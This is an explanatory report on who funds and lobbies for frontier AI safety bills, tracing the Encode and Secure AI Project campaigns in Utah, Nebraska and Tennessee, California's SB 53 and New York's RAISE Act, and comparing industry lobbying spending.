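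The news organisation ProPublica, which has a database of federal lobbying, warns that some organisations include state lobbying in their federal reports. It says this spending "doesn't belong in the report", but the law allows groups that use the tax definition to include it. If a nonprofit reports $100,000 to Congress and $60,000 to California for the same quarter, it may have spent $160,000 altogether, or only $100,000 if the federal figure already includes the state spending. The federal form has a box for the accounting method, which anyone adding up totals should check first.

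### Tracing a donor

Nonprofits file a public annual return, Form 990, which gives their revenue, spending and top staff's pay. They report large donations on an attachment, Schedule B, but the public generally cannot see anything that identifies the donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have had to give the IRS only the amounts, not the donors' names.

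A charity's funding is often easier to trace from its donors' disclosures. A private foundation must list every grant on its annual return, Form 990-PF, with the recipient, purpose and amount. The Omidyar Network Fund's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024 itemises about $38 million in grants, including $1,000 that an employee directed to Doctors Without Borders. Public charities must also list their larger grants to other organisations. Some foundations publish their grants online too, such as the Heising-Simons Foundation in *Search our awards*.

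This method fails when the money comes from an individual or a company, because neither files a public return that lists gifts. It also fails with donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The charity lists the grants it pays but not which donor recommended them. For example, Hopelab, a nonprofit that works on young people's mental health and has funded Encode, received $15.7 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Hopelab Foundation Inc*, a profile that draws on tax filings. About 70 per cent came from Vanguard Charitable and National Philanthropic Trust, two large sponsors of donor-advised funds. A researcher can trace Encode's money to Hopelab, and much of Hopelab's money to these two sponsors, but not to the donors who recommended the grants.

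The same thing happens in elections, where super PACs must name their donors, but a named donor may be a 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its own. Public First Action, an AI safety 501(c)(4) with ties to three PACs, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, and other donors gave the remaining $60 million.

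Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the group passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs while keeping the original donors anonymous. The article calls this ironic for an organisation that wants AI companies to be more transparent. The complaint is fair, even though the arrangement is legal.

Nonprofits can publish more than the law requires. Epoch AI, a research group, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*. The list includes $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. An advocacy group could publish a similar list, though it might lose donors who want privacy.

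### Who funds Encode AI and the Secure AI Project?

Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, disclosed in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports this and adds two grants from 2024 tax documents, one from Hopelab and one from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Grantmakers' own records add three more grants to the two organisations:

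| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Hopelab | 2024 | $125,000 | Tax documents, via the Washington Examiner |
| Encode | Heising-Simons Foundation | 2024 | $100,000 | Tax documents, via the Washington Examiner |
| Encode | Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $50,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Encode | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $516,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
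| Secure AI Project | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $520,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The Omidyar Network Fund's 2024 return lists no grant to Encode or to the March On Foundation, the charity that received Tallinn's 2024 grant on Encode's behalf. The Omidyar money may have ended before 2024, or come from another part of the network, which includes a company that does not have to publish its grants.

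Hopelab is another possibility. The Washington Examiner describes it as part of the broader Omidyar Network, and the two organisations' filings show that Pamela Omidyar and Jeffrey Alvord sit on both boards. But Hopelab is a separate legal entity with other funders, so its grant is not simply Omidyar money.

The Washington Examiner describes Encode as funded by left-of-centre foundations and does not mention Tallinn. That was a reasonable reading of the 2024 returns, but it was out of date because Tallinn's 2025 grant is more than twice what Hopelab and Heising-Simons together gave in 2024.

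Another large grant may be missing from the table. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, mentions a "fairly large grant" to Encode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the smaller grant is the $516,000 one, the institute gave more than that. The institute's tax return should eventually show the amount.

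The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, so Tallinn's grant is public only because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations. The fund's running list gives the amount as $383,000. But the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that some applicants received a "speculation grant" before the evaluation ended, and that this grant replaced the final recommendation if it was larger. The Secure AI Project's speculation grant was $520,000, so it replaced the lower figure.

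The Washington Examiner also links the project to Moskovitz, because Nick Beckstead and another senior staff member used to work at Open Philanthropy. Their old jobs are not evidence that Moskovitz gave it money, though he may well have. He joined Tallinn as a funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The list for that round includes neither the Secure AI Project nor Encode, but they may not have applied.

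According to the forum post, the Secure AI Project was looking for money for 2026 and 2027 and especially wanted donations of any size from individuals, to show "a broader base of support". This suggests it relied on a few large donors at the time.

State lobbying reports are unlikely to identify the donors. Nebraska requires a group to name only donors who give money specifically for lobbying, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its 2025 grants to both groups as general support. Federal returns will not help much with recent campaigns either. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year can wait until November 2027 to file its 2026 return, and so can a foundation that funded its work in the 2026 legislative sessions.

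## What do the records show in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee?

In early 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project backed frontier AI bills in three Republican-controlled states: Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. None of the bills became law. Much of the public information about the lobbying comes from two Washington Examiner articles. Most of the dates in the articles match the legislative records, but the articles omit the most important event in the Nebraska bill's history.

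### Utah: HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, introduced HB 286 on 19 January 2026. It covered developers that had trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. They would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the bill's original text, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a covered developer ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to attract children, it would also have needed a child protection plan.

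Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days and summarise the catastrophic risks from using their models internally every three months. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, well before the bill was introduced. Utah opened registration for 2026 on 15 December, so he could have waited if he had only wanted to lobby during the 2026 session. Around the time of the bill's introduction, the project also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House, and a local official to lobby for it. On 14 January, Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign for the state senate.

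The Washington Examiner describes the two groups as "quietly stoking the flames" in Utah. That is a little unfair, because Fiefia's own press release quotes both of them. The release, which Utah Policy reproduces as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, credits "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" and ends with a paragraph about each organisation. It does not mention that one of them had just given Fiefia money.

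The release also cites a poll in which 90 per cent of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to have safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". It does not name the poll's funder, but this is almost certainly the poll on the bill that Encode paid for and the Secure AI Project helped to commission. The result is less impressive than it looks, since few people would tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children. The question, as worded in the release, does not mention fines or the White House's objections.

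Encode then sent mass text messages that cited its poll, blamed the opposition on "an unelected White House bureaucrat" and asked people to press their representatives to support the bill. Utah does not regulate such appeals as lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *Practical Guidance* (2023) for the state, so the texts need not appear in any lobbying filing.

The dates of the bill's progress come from a Utah House of Representatives committee report (2026) and two bill-tracking sites, FastDemocracy (*Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026) and BillTrack50 (2026).

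| Date | Event in Utah |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Doris registers as a lobbyist |
| 14 January 2026 | Encode gives $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign |
| 19 January | Fiefia introduces HB 286 |
| 27 January | A House committee recommends a revised version, 8–0, with two members not voting |
| 5 February | The House "circles" the bill, which puts it on hold without a vote |
| 12 February | The White House sends a memo opposing the bill |
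| 6 March | The House files the bill among those that did not pass |

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a one-sentence memo that calls the bill "unfixable" and makes no legal argument. PYMNTS wrote that the memo "had its intended effect", and Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* dates the memo to a few days before Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill. But FastDemocracy dates the circling to a week before the memo. If the House circled the bill only once, the memo came too late to be the cause. The House may have taken the bill up again and circled it a second time, which FastDemocracy's list would not show because it stops at 5 February.

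The White House had also been talking to Fiefia in private, so the order of events matters less than it seems to. Axios' *Scoop*, which revealed the memo, reported that officials had spent two weeks urging him to drop the bill. If the article came out soon after the memo, those conversations began around the end of January, before the House put the bill on hold. One of its sources said the White House official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would make the official happy. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

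Fiefia told Axios that he and the White House "did not fully align on the path forward" and that he still hoped for common ground. He did not respond to the Washington Examiner's request for comment on its article about the two groups. Adam Billen of Encode told the newspaper that his group had worked with policymakers, organisations and "survivor parents" on both sides of the aisle. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, said that 91 per cent of Republicans and 91 per cent of Democrats supported the bill. The Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) records that the parent-teacher association also supported it.

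### Nebraska: LB 1083

In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same firm, Radcliffe Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January. Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced LB 1083 on 15 January. Most of the dates below come from LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

| Date | Event in Nebraska |
|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | Both groups retain Radcliffe Gilbertson & Brady |
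| 15 January | Storer introduces LB 1083 |
| 9 February | The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee holds a hearing |
| 19 February | Storer names LB 1083 as a priority bill |
| 24 March | The bill reaches the full Legislature with an amendment that replaces its whole text |
| 17 April | The session ends and LB 1083 lapses; the governor signs LB 525, a chatbot law |

The Washington Examiner points to the dates and the shared firm, but the dates are weak evidence because everyone who lobbies in Nebraska has to register again each year. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Journal* (2026) for 12 January lists everyone who had registered by 11 January. The list runs for many pages and includes Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple.

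The shared firm is better evidence of coordination, though it also has many unrelated clients. They appear to include the tobacco company Altria, according to a list of lobbying clients that the Nebraska Legislature (2025) published the year before. The two groups surely did coordinate in Nebraska, but their joint poll and press release in Utah are a better reason to think so than their choice of lobbyist.

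Together the groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, not counting staff time. The Washington Examiner calls this a considerable sum for a state. If they split it evenly, each spent about $25,000. The Nebraska Legislature's *Quarterly Reports of Lobbyists and Principals* for 2024 give some idea of typical spending. In the first quarter of that year, Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund paid one of its lobbyists $24,000, the City of Lincoln paid a firm $22,500, Madonna Rehabilitation Hospital paid $17,500, Mastercard paid $8,750, and the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm paid about $6,500. An even split would put each AI group near the top of the range for clients like these, though a hospital or a city might spend as much.

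As introduced, LB 1083 resembled the Utah bill. It required safety plans from large frontier developers and from companies whose chatbots had at least 10 million monthly users in the United States. In *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, Storer (2026) doesn't mention either group, but cites "recent events" and warnings from AI companies and independent experts.

Doris testified for the bill at the February hearing. So did people from the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Nobody testified against it, even though several of the largest technology companies had lobbyists in the state.

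The committee then voted 7–0, with one member absent, to send LB 1083, a frontier AI bill, to the full Legislature. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) shows that the amendment, AM 2618, replaced all of the bill's language with the text of LB 939, a chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman, so the version the senators approved no longer contained anything about catastrophic risk.

Murman's replacement text was probably harsher on chatbot companies than the original LB 1083, which left enforcement mainly to the attorney general. The replacement would have required companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of engagement and profit, kept children away from chatbots' human-like features, and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident or their actual losses, whichever was greater. It would not have applied to frontier developers without such a chatbot.

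The committee statement gives no reason for the change. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, includes Nebraska among the states where frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure. It adds that the December executive order exempts child safety measures from its preemption plans, which gave legislators a reason to keep the chatbot provisions and drop the rest. This plausibly explains the committee's decision, but nobody in Nebraska seems to have confirmed it.

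The Legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on 17 April, the last day of the session, without voting it down. It was clearing out its unfinished bills. LegiPlex's *Nebraska 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026) shows unrelated bills failing on the same day, including one about traditional healing services.

Nebraska's senators did agree to regulate chatbots. They passed LB 525 by 49–0, and the governor signed it on the day LB 1083 died, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Nebraska Legislature Bill 525* (2026). LB 525 began in January 2025 as a bill on the privacy of farm data. The history on FastDemocracy (2026) shows that legislators later amended it, and the final version also contains the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act.

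The Washington Examiner published its article on the three states five days after the session ended, but still described the groups as trying to advance LB 1083. It described the bill as applying to companies that operate chatbots, and did not mention the frontier provisions or the committee's removal of them a month earlier.

### Tennessee: HB 1898 and SB 2171

The Tennessee bill got further than the other two. Deputy House Speaker Jason Zachary filed it as HB 1898, and Senator Ken Yager sponsored the Senate version, SB 2171. Both are Republicans. Most of the dates come from LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026).

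| Date | Event in Tennessee |
|---|---|
| Before introduction | Both groups register lobbyists |
| 22 January 2026 | Zachary files HB 1898 |
| 2 February | Yager introduces SB 2171 |
| 18–30 March | HB 1898 clears two House committees and a subcommittee without a vote against it |
| 24 March | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears SB 2171 |
| 7 April | The Senate Commerce and Labor Committee narrows SB 2171 and approves it, 6–3 |
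| 15 April | The Senate sends SB 2171 back to the Commerce and Labor Committee |
| 16 April | The House passes HB 1898, 94–0 |
| 24 April | SB 2171 is dead |

The two groups appear to have shared a lobbying firm in Tennessee too. They also ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, though neither is based in the state. The campaign relied heavily on a commissioned poll, probably the one the sponsors cited when announcing the bill. Anchor Research surveyed 503 likely voters in February and found that 88 per cent supported the legislation. The sample is big enough, with a margin of error of about four points. But the wording, "safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children", is nearly identical to the wording in Utah and has the same weakness.

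The poll evidently mattered to Senator Yager, or at least to how he explained himself. According to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* (2026), he said that when "nine out of 10 voters say they want action", he did not need to think twice. Zachary spoke as a father and pointed to chatbots that had contributed to children's deaths. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come up only at the end of their announcement.

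NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill in the Senate. Bos (2026) sent *Letter of Opposition* to the Judiciary Committee the day before its hearing, and NetChoice (2026) wrote to the Commerce and Labor Committee on 6 April. The second letter's most serious argument is that requiring a safety plan may compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, because a plan describes a company's judgments about risk and how it makes decisions. NetChoice also warns in that letter that the administration's new task force could sue Tennessee over the law.

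The association's argument about small businesses is much weaker. Its example is a Nashville start-up with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding that has to hire auditors and write catastrophic risk assessments. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot providers with at least $25 million, so this start-up would have had no duties under it. Small firms could still have lost out if a big provider switched off features in Tennessee to avoid the law, a point the association also makes in its letter.

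Two other groups wrote to oppose the House version but did not stop the bill in the House. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected to a patchwork of state laws. CCAGW (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, objected to fines for companies that fail to publish a safety plan.

The White House had more effect. At the Judiciary hearing in March, Yager was still promoting a bill that covered both frontier models and chatbots. Two weeks later, MultiState reports, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an automated summary of that second hearing, reports that he told the committee the White House had suggested narrowing the bill. The summary is poor evidence by itself and misspells Yager's name, but FastDemocracy (2026) lists the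 same 6–3 vote, and Doris gave much the same account of the White House's role a week later.

Doris told the state's AI Advisory Council on 14 April that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the version before the Senate included its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He presented this as an advantage, since the bill now fell within the administration's exceptions for child safety. The Secure AI Project seems to have decided that a much narrower bill was better than none.

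The sources disagree about how much of the frontier section survived. StateScoop describes a narrower bill that still covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while MultiState calls the bill "gutted". They may be describing different versions, because the House and Senate were amending the bill separately and two more Senate amendments appeared on 14 April. In its letter of 13 April, CCAGW was still criticizing duties for AI developers in the House bill. Three days later the House adopted another amendment from Zachary, 92–1, and then passed the bill 94–0. The 94–0 vote is better evidence of support for the frontier rules than Nebraska's 7–0 vote only if that amendment left the rules in place.

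This made little difference, because the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before. Neither tracker lists a reason. The White House had refused to suggest changes to Utah's bill but had apparently suggested some for Tennessee's, and both bills died. A separate chatbot bill, SB 1700, passed the Tennessee Senate 31–0 on 14 April and the House 90–0 a week later, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 1700* (2026).

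Events in Nebraska and Tennessee suggest a drawback to combining child safety with catastrophic risk in one bill. The combination brought in parents' groups and churches and polled very well, but it also meant legislators could drop the catastrophic-risk half, tell the White House they had listened, and still vote to protect children.

### What the timing can prove

The Washington Examiner finds a "familiar pattern" in the three states, in which the groups register lobbyists and a Republican soon introduces the kind of bill they support. Lobbying law produces this order whenever a group has any part in preparing a bill. Nebraska, for instance, requires lobbyists to register before they start lobbying. It would have been more newsworthy if a group had discussed the bill with Storer in December and not registered until February.

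The rule is slightly looser in Tennessee, where lobbyists and their employers have seven days to register, so a registration may come a few days after the first conversation with a legislator. BillTrack50's *TN SB1574* (2026) describes a proposal to change the deadline to seven business days.

The dates in the registers don't show whether, in any of the three states, the groups wrote a bill and then looked for a sponsor, or a legislator worried about chatbots asked them for help, as Scott Wiener did in California with SB 1047. The Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that it gets a lot of "inbound interest" from elected officials. The dates don't contradict this, though the group would say the same in either case.

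The wording of the bills is stronger evidence of the groups' involvement than the dates are. The Utah and Nebraska bills share the 10²⁶ threshold, the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, and the summaries of internal risks every three months. Axios notes that Utah's bill resembles California's law, SB 53, so legislators could have copied some of this on their own. But all three bills also require some kind of child protection plan, which can't have come from SB 53 because it has none. Someone probably circulated a common draft, and the two groups are the obvious candidates, though even a shared draft would not show who contacted whom first. The bills also differed in places. Nebraska's included a fund for young people's mental health, and Utah's sent incident reports to the state's AI policy office instead of the attorney general.

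Encode gave the $10,000 five days before Fiefia introduced the bill, which is long and technical. It is very unlikely that he thought of it and had it drafted in those five days. The project's lobbyist had been registered for three months, and Billen's statement in the announcement praises Fiefia for "again leading the way", which suggests that Encode already considered him an ally. The donation looks more like support for a friendly legislator who was running for higher office. That is a normal reason to give, though the money may also have made him keener to push the bill or to stay with it when the White House called.

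The Washington Examiner reports no donation to Storer, Yager or Zachary, who introduced similar bills in the same month or soon after, so a donation to the sponsor was apparently not necessary to get such a bill introduced. A gift to Fiefia also cannot explain why eight members of a committee supported his bill. To argue that money changed a vote, one would need evidence of contributions to those members and, ideally, some sign that they had previously held a different view. Utah had no floor vote that money could have influenced.

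### Which records would show more

Some of the missing evidence is probably already public. If the groups' January registrations in Nebraska list AI safety plans as a matter they expected to lobby on, the groups knew roughly what would be in the bill before Storer introduced it. The end-of-session statements should reveal more, because they give the lobbyist's position on each bill. They could show whether the groups kept supporting LB 1083 after the committee replaced its text, and whether they worked on LB 525.

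The State of Tennessee lets anyone search its register by employer, lobbyist and year to check when the groups registered and whether they used the same firm. The register will be less helpful on money, because employers do not have to itemise their spending, according to Alliance for Justice's *Practical Guidance* (2023) for Tennessee. In Utah, campaign finance reports would show what share of Fiefia's funds the $10,000 made up and whether Encode gave to anyone else.

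Colorado has a better lobbying register. For a 2025 bill, Colorado Capitol Watch lists every lobbyist with the client, position and date. Nick Beckstead and two others are listed as "Supporting" for the Secure AI Project from 14 February, and two more lobbyists from 28 February. TechNet, an industry group, is listed as "Opposing" from 1 February. With a similar list for Tennessee, a researcher could see whether the Secure AI Project's position changed after the Senate committee removed the frontier rules.

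Even Colorado's register would not show who had the idea for a bill. Finding that out would require the legislator's original drafting request, early drafts, and emails with the groups, where state records laws allow their release. A lobbying register would probably not show the White House's part either. The public knows about White House pressure in Utah because someone gave Axios the memo and described the phone calls. It knows about the White House's edits in Tennessee mostly because Doris, a lobbyist for the bill, mentioned them at a public meeting.

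## What do the records show in California and New York, and how does industry spending compare?

The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills all died, but California and New York have passed frontier AI laws. Committee papers and news reports from those two states give a fair idea of what the AI safety groups won and lost, but the groups' spending is much harder to trace.

### What a bill's sponsor does in California

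When a California committee hears a bill, its staff publish an analysis that names any outside sponsors. A sponsor proposes the bill and typically also finds witnesses and supporters and helps negotiate amendments, though the bill's author decides what goes in. Sponsors don't have to be advocacy groups. The California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, sponsored a 2025 bill on web browsers, AB 566, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*.

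The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. The Secure AI Project had in effect replaced the Action Fund.

A group can sponsor a bill without employing anyone who meets the state's definition of a lobbyist. Sponsorship is good evidence that a group worked on a bill, but it doesn't show how much the group spent. Some records call a sponsor a "source". For example, CalMatters includes "Economic Security California Action (co-source)" among the names it links to Economic Security Project Action. This looks like a separate organisation but is the same group in its role as a sponsor.

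### What changed in SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to have outside auditors check their safeguards. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers. The version of SB 53 that Governor Newsom signed has none of these provisions.

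After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Until then, SB 53 had dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing service. In July, Wiener added provisions on safety plans and incident reports to carry out the working group's recommendations. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 before he added them, so that vote isn't evidence that senators supported safety plans.

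The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stronger. Its July amendments added annual outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent threat. They also would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, though they would not have required developers to have that ability.

Two of the committee's additions, the audits and the shutdown disclosure, were removed by the end of the summer. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main provisions.

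| Provision | At its strongest, summer 2025 | As passed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which a developer has the full duties | $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
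| Risks from models used inside the company | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer always reports it | Developer reports it if someone dies or is injured |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
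| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The change to the rule on theft is probably worse than it looks. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The July text required a developer to tell the state if someone stole the weights. Under the law, if a foreign government copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

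The penalty also became much smaller relative to developers' revenue. Under the summer version, a $10 million fine would have been 10 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer with the full duties. The final maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any developer with those duties, and far less for the largest ones.

One threshold changed in the sponsors' favour, as the law counts an incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, down from more than 100 in the July text. But the final definition excludes losses in share value and harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

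The final bill also stops cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's summary, this applies to any local rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025. The sponsors won a law that preempts local governments while Encode was running a coalition against federal preemption of the states. The two positions are compatible, since the state had at least replaced local rules with a law of its own, and few cities were likely to regulate frontier models anyway.

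How well the sponsors did depends on which version of the bill the law is compared with. They lost a lot between July and September, but the law includes safety plans and incident reports, which the bill the Senate passed in the spring did not. It also kept CalCompute, which mattered a great deal to Economic Security California Action.

It is hard to say how much of this the sponsors caused. The safety plans and the audit requirement both followed the report of Newsom's own working group. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one, so the sponsors were in a weak position to refuse amendments that made him more likely to sign.

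The opponents' role is a little clearer. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, the association that later opposed Tennessee's bill, all took the position "oppose unless amended", which is how groups tell a bill's author that changes might end their opposition. The September analysis still lists all three as opposed, but it includes a warning that some groups may not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before.

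### What the sponsors spent on it

Nobody seems to have published a total for what the three sponsors spent on SB 53, and their quarterly filings can't be used to calculate an exact one because they don't divide spending by bill. California Target Book, a political data service, warns that lobbying reports give a bill's number but not its session. Because California reuses bill numbers, a search of the filings for "SB 53" can bring up lobbying on an unrelated bill from an earlier session.

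Filers also leave old bills on their forms. A coalition report for January to March 2025, filed under the name of the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative, lists SB 1047 and at least six other bills. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September. The coalition probably copied the list from an earlier quarter, though it may have had a reason to keep discussing the bill.

The sponsors' funders occasionally appear in other documents. In a press release from Scott Wiener's office, the chief executive of the Omidyar Network, which was Encode's main funder in 2023, praises SB 53 for giving companies clarity and "democratizing" AI. This shows that the network liked the law, but not that it paid for any of the lobbying.

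### New York and the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was in some ways tougher than SB 53. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* compares the two. New York's bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, regardless of revenue, so it would have covered a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to train large models but has nothing to sell. The bill required safety plans to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, and it barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

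In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, so lobbyists who had lost in the legislature had another six months to try to influence Governor Hochul. Transformer reported that most insiders did not expect a veto but worried that she would weaken the bill.

The most active opponent was the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to state records, it signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. One contract, with J Strategies, was for "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising petitions, social media posts and community outreach. California's forms would have recorded only a payee, an amount and a code.

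The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements. Almost $60,000 went to Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than 6 million times at about a cent per showing. Facebook advertisements cost roughly three times as much. Some came with a form letter for readers to send to Hochul. Encode used a similar method in Utah, where it sent voters mass texts about HB 286.

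Assembly Member Alex Bores, who introduced the RAISE Act, said the money had "drowned out" the debate. Hochul still signed the bill in December, but with transparency duties similar to SB 53's, so opponents who wanted a weaker bill got at least part of what they wanted. If the lobbying was the reason, a few hundred thousand dollars would be a small price for that. Hochul may also have preferred to match California. Almost everyone involved said they would rather have one standard than several.

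Companies could also influence the bill while spending very little. Bores said he gave the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before the fight over the governor's signature, and a second draft before he introduced the bill. Some sent detailed comments. He complained that certain venture capital groups in California had ignored the drafts and then paid for campaigns against the bill.

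Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, so the company may have wanted to influence the negotiations with Hochul. The registration does not show what Anthropic asked for, and the company may also have been preparing for the 2026 session.

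Transformer gives no spending figure for the bill's supporters, who included labour groups, start-ups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Encode says it helped pass the law. If Encode spent more than $5,000 on lobbying in New York that year, it had to register with the state, and its reports should be in the same database as the American Innovators Network's contracts. The opponents probably outspent the supporters, but the size of the gap can't be known until someone adds up the supporters' filings.

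Lobbying in New York is likely to continue, because a "RAISE Act 2.0" was proposed in November 2026. Lobbyists there report every two months, so their filings for November and December should be the first to indicate who is working on it.

### The sums compared

Good figures for both sides are not available for any one government in the same year. The table therefore lists them separately, and most of the rows cannot be compared directly.

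Only one figure for an AI safety group comes directly from a filing: the one in Americans for Responsible Innovation's (ARI) report for the third quarter of 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). Douglass Calidas submitted that report, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* names him as ARI's lobbyist. The figures for Encode, the Center for AI Policy and OpenAI come from Congress.wiki and Legis1, which compile federal filings. These figures are good enough to show the scale, but the original reports are a better source for exact totals.

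The combined figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that reviewed the companies' disclosures in October 2026. The total for lobbying firms is from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

| Government | Who paid | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
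|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Google | 2025, to about September | Nearly $700,000 | Lobbying on all subjects |
| New York | American Innovators Network | 2025, to about October | More than $250,000 | Value of contracts with lobbying firms |
| Federal | ARI | Third quarter of 2024 | $230,000 | Its own report |
| Federal | Center for AI Policy | 2024 to second quarter of 2025 | $531,720 | Its own reports |
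| Federal | Encode | Three quarterly reports | $90,000 | One outside firm |
| Federal | OpenAI | November 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | $5.33 million | Lobbying on all subjects |
| Federal | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third quarter of 2026 | About $7.5 million | Lobbying on all subjects |
| Federal | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | About $37 million | Lobbying on all subjects |
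| Federal | All clients of lobbying firms | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Work related to AI |

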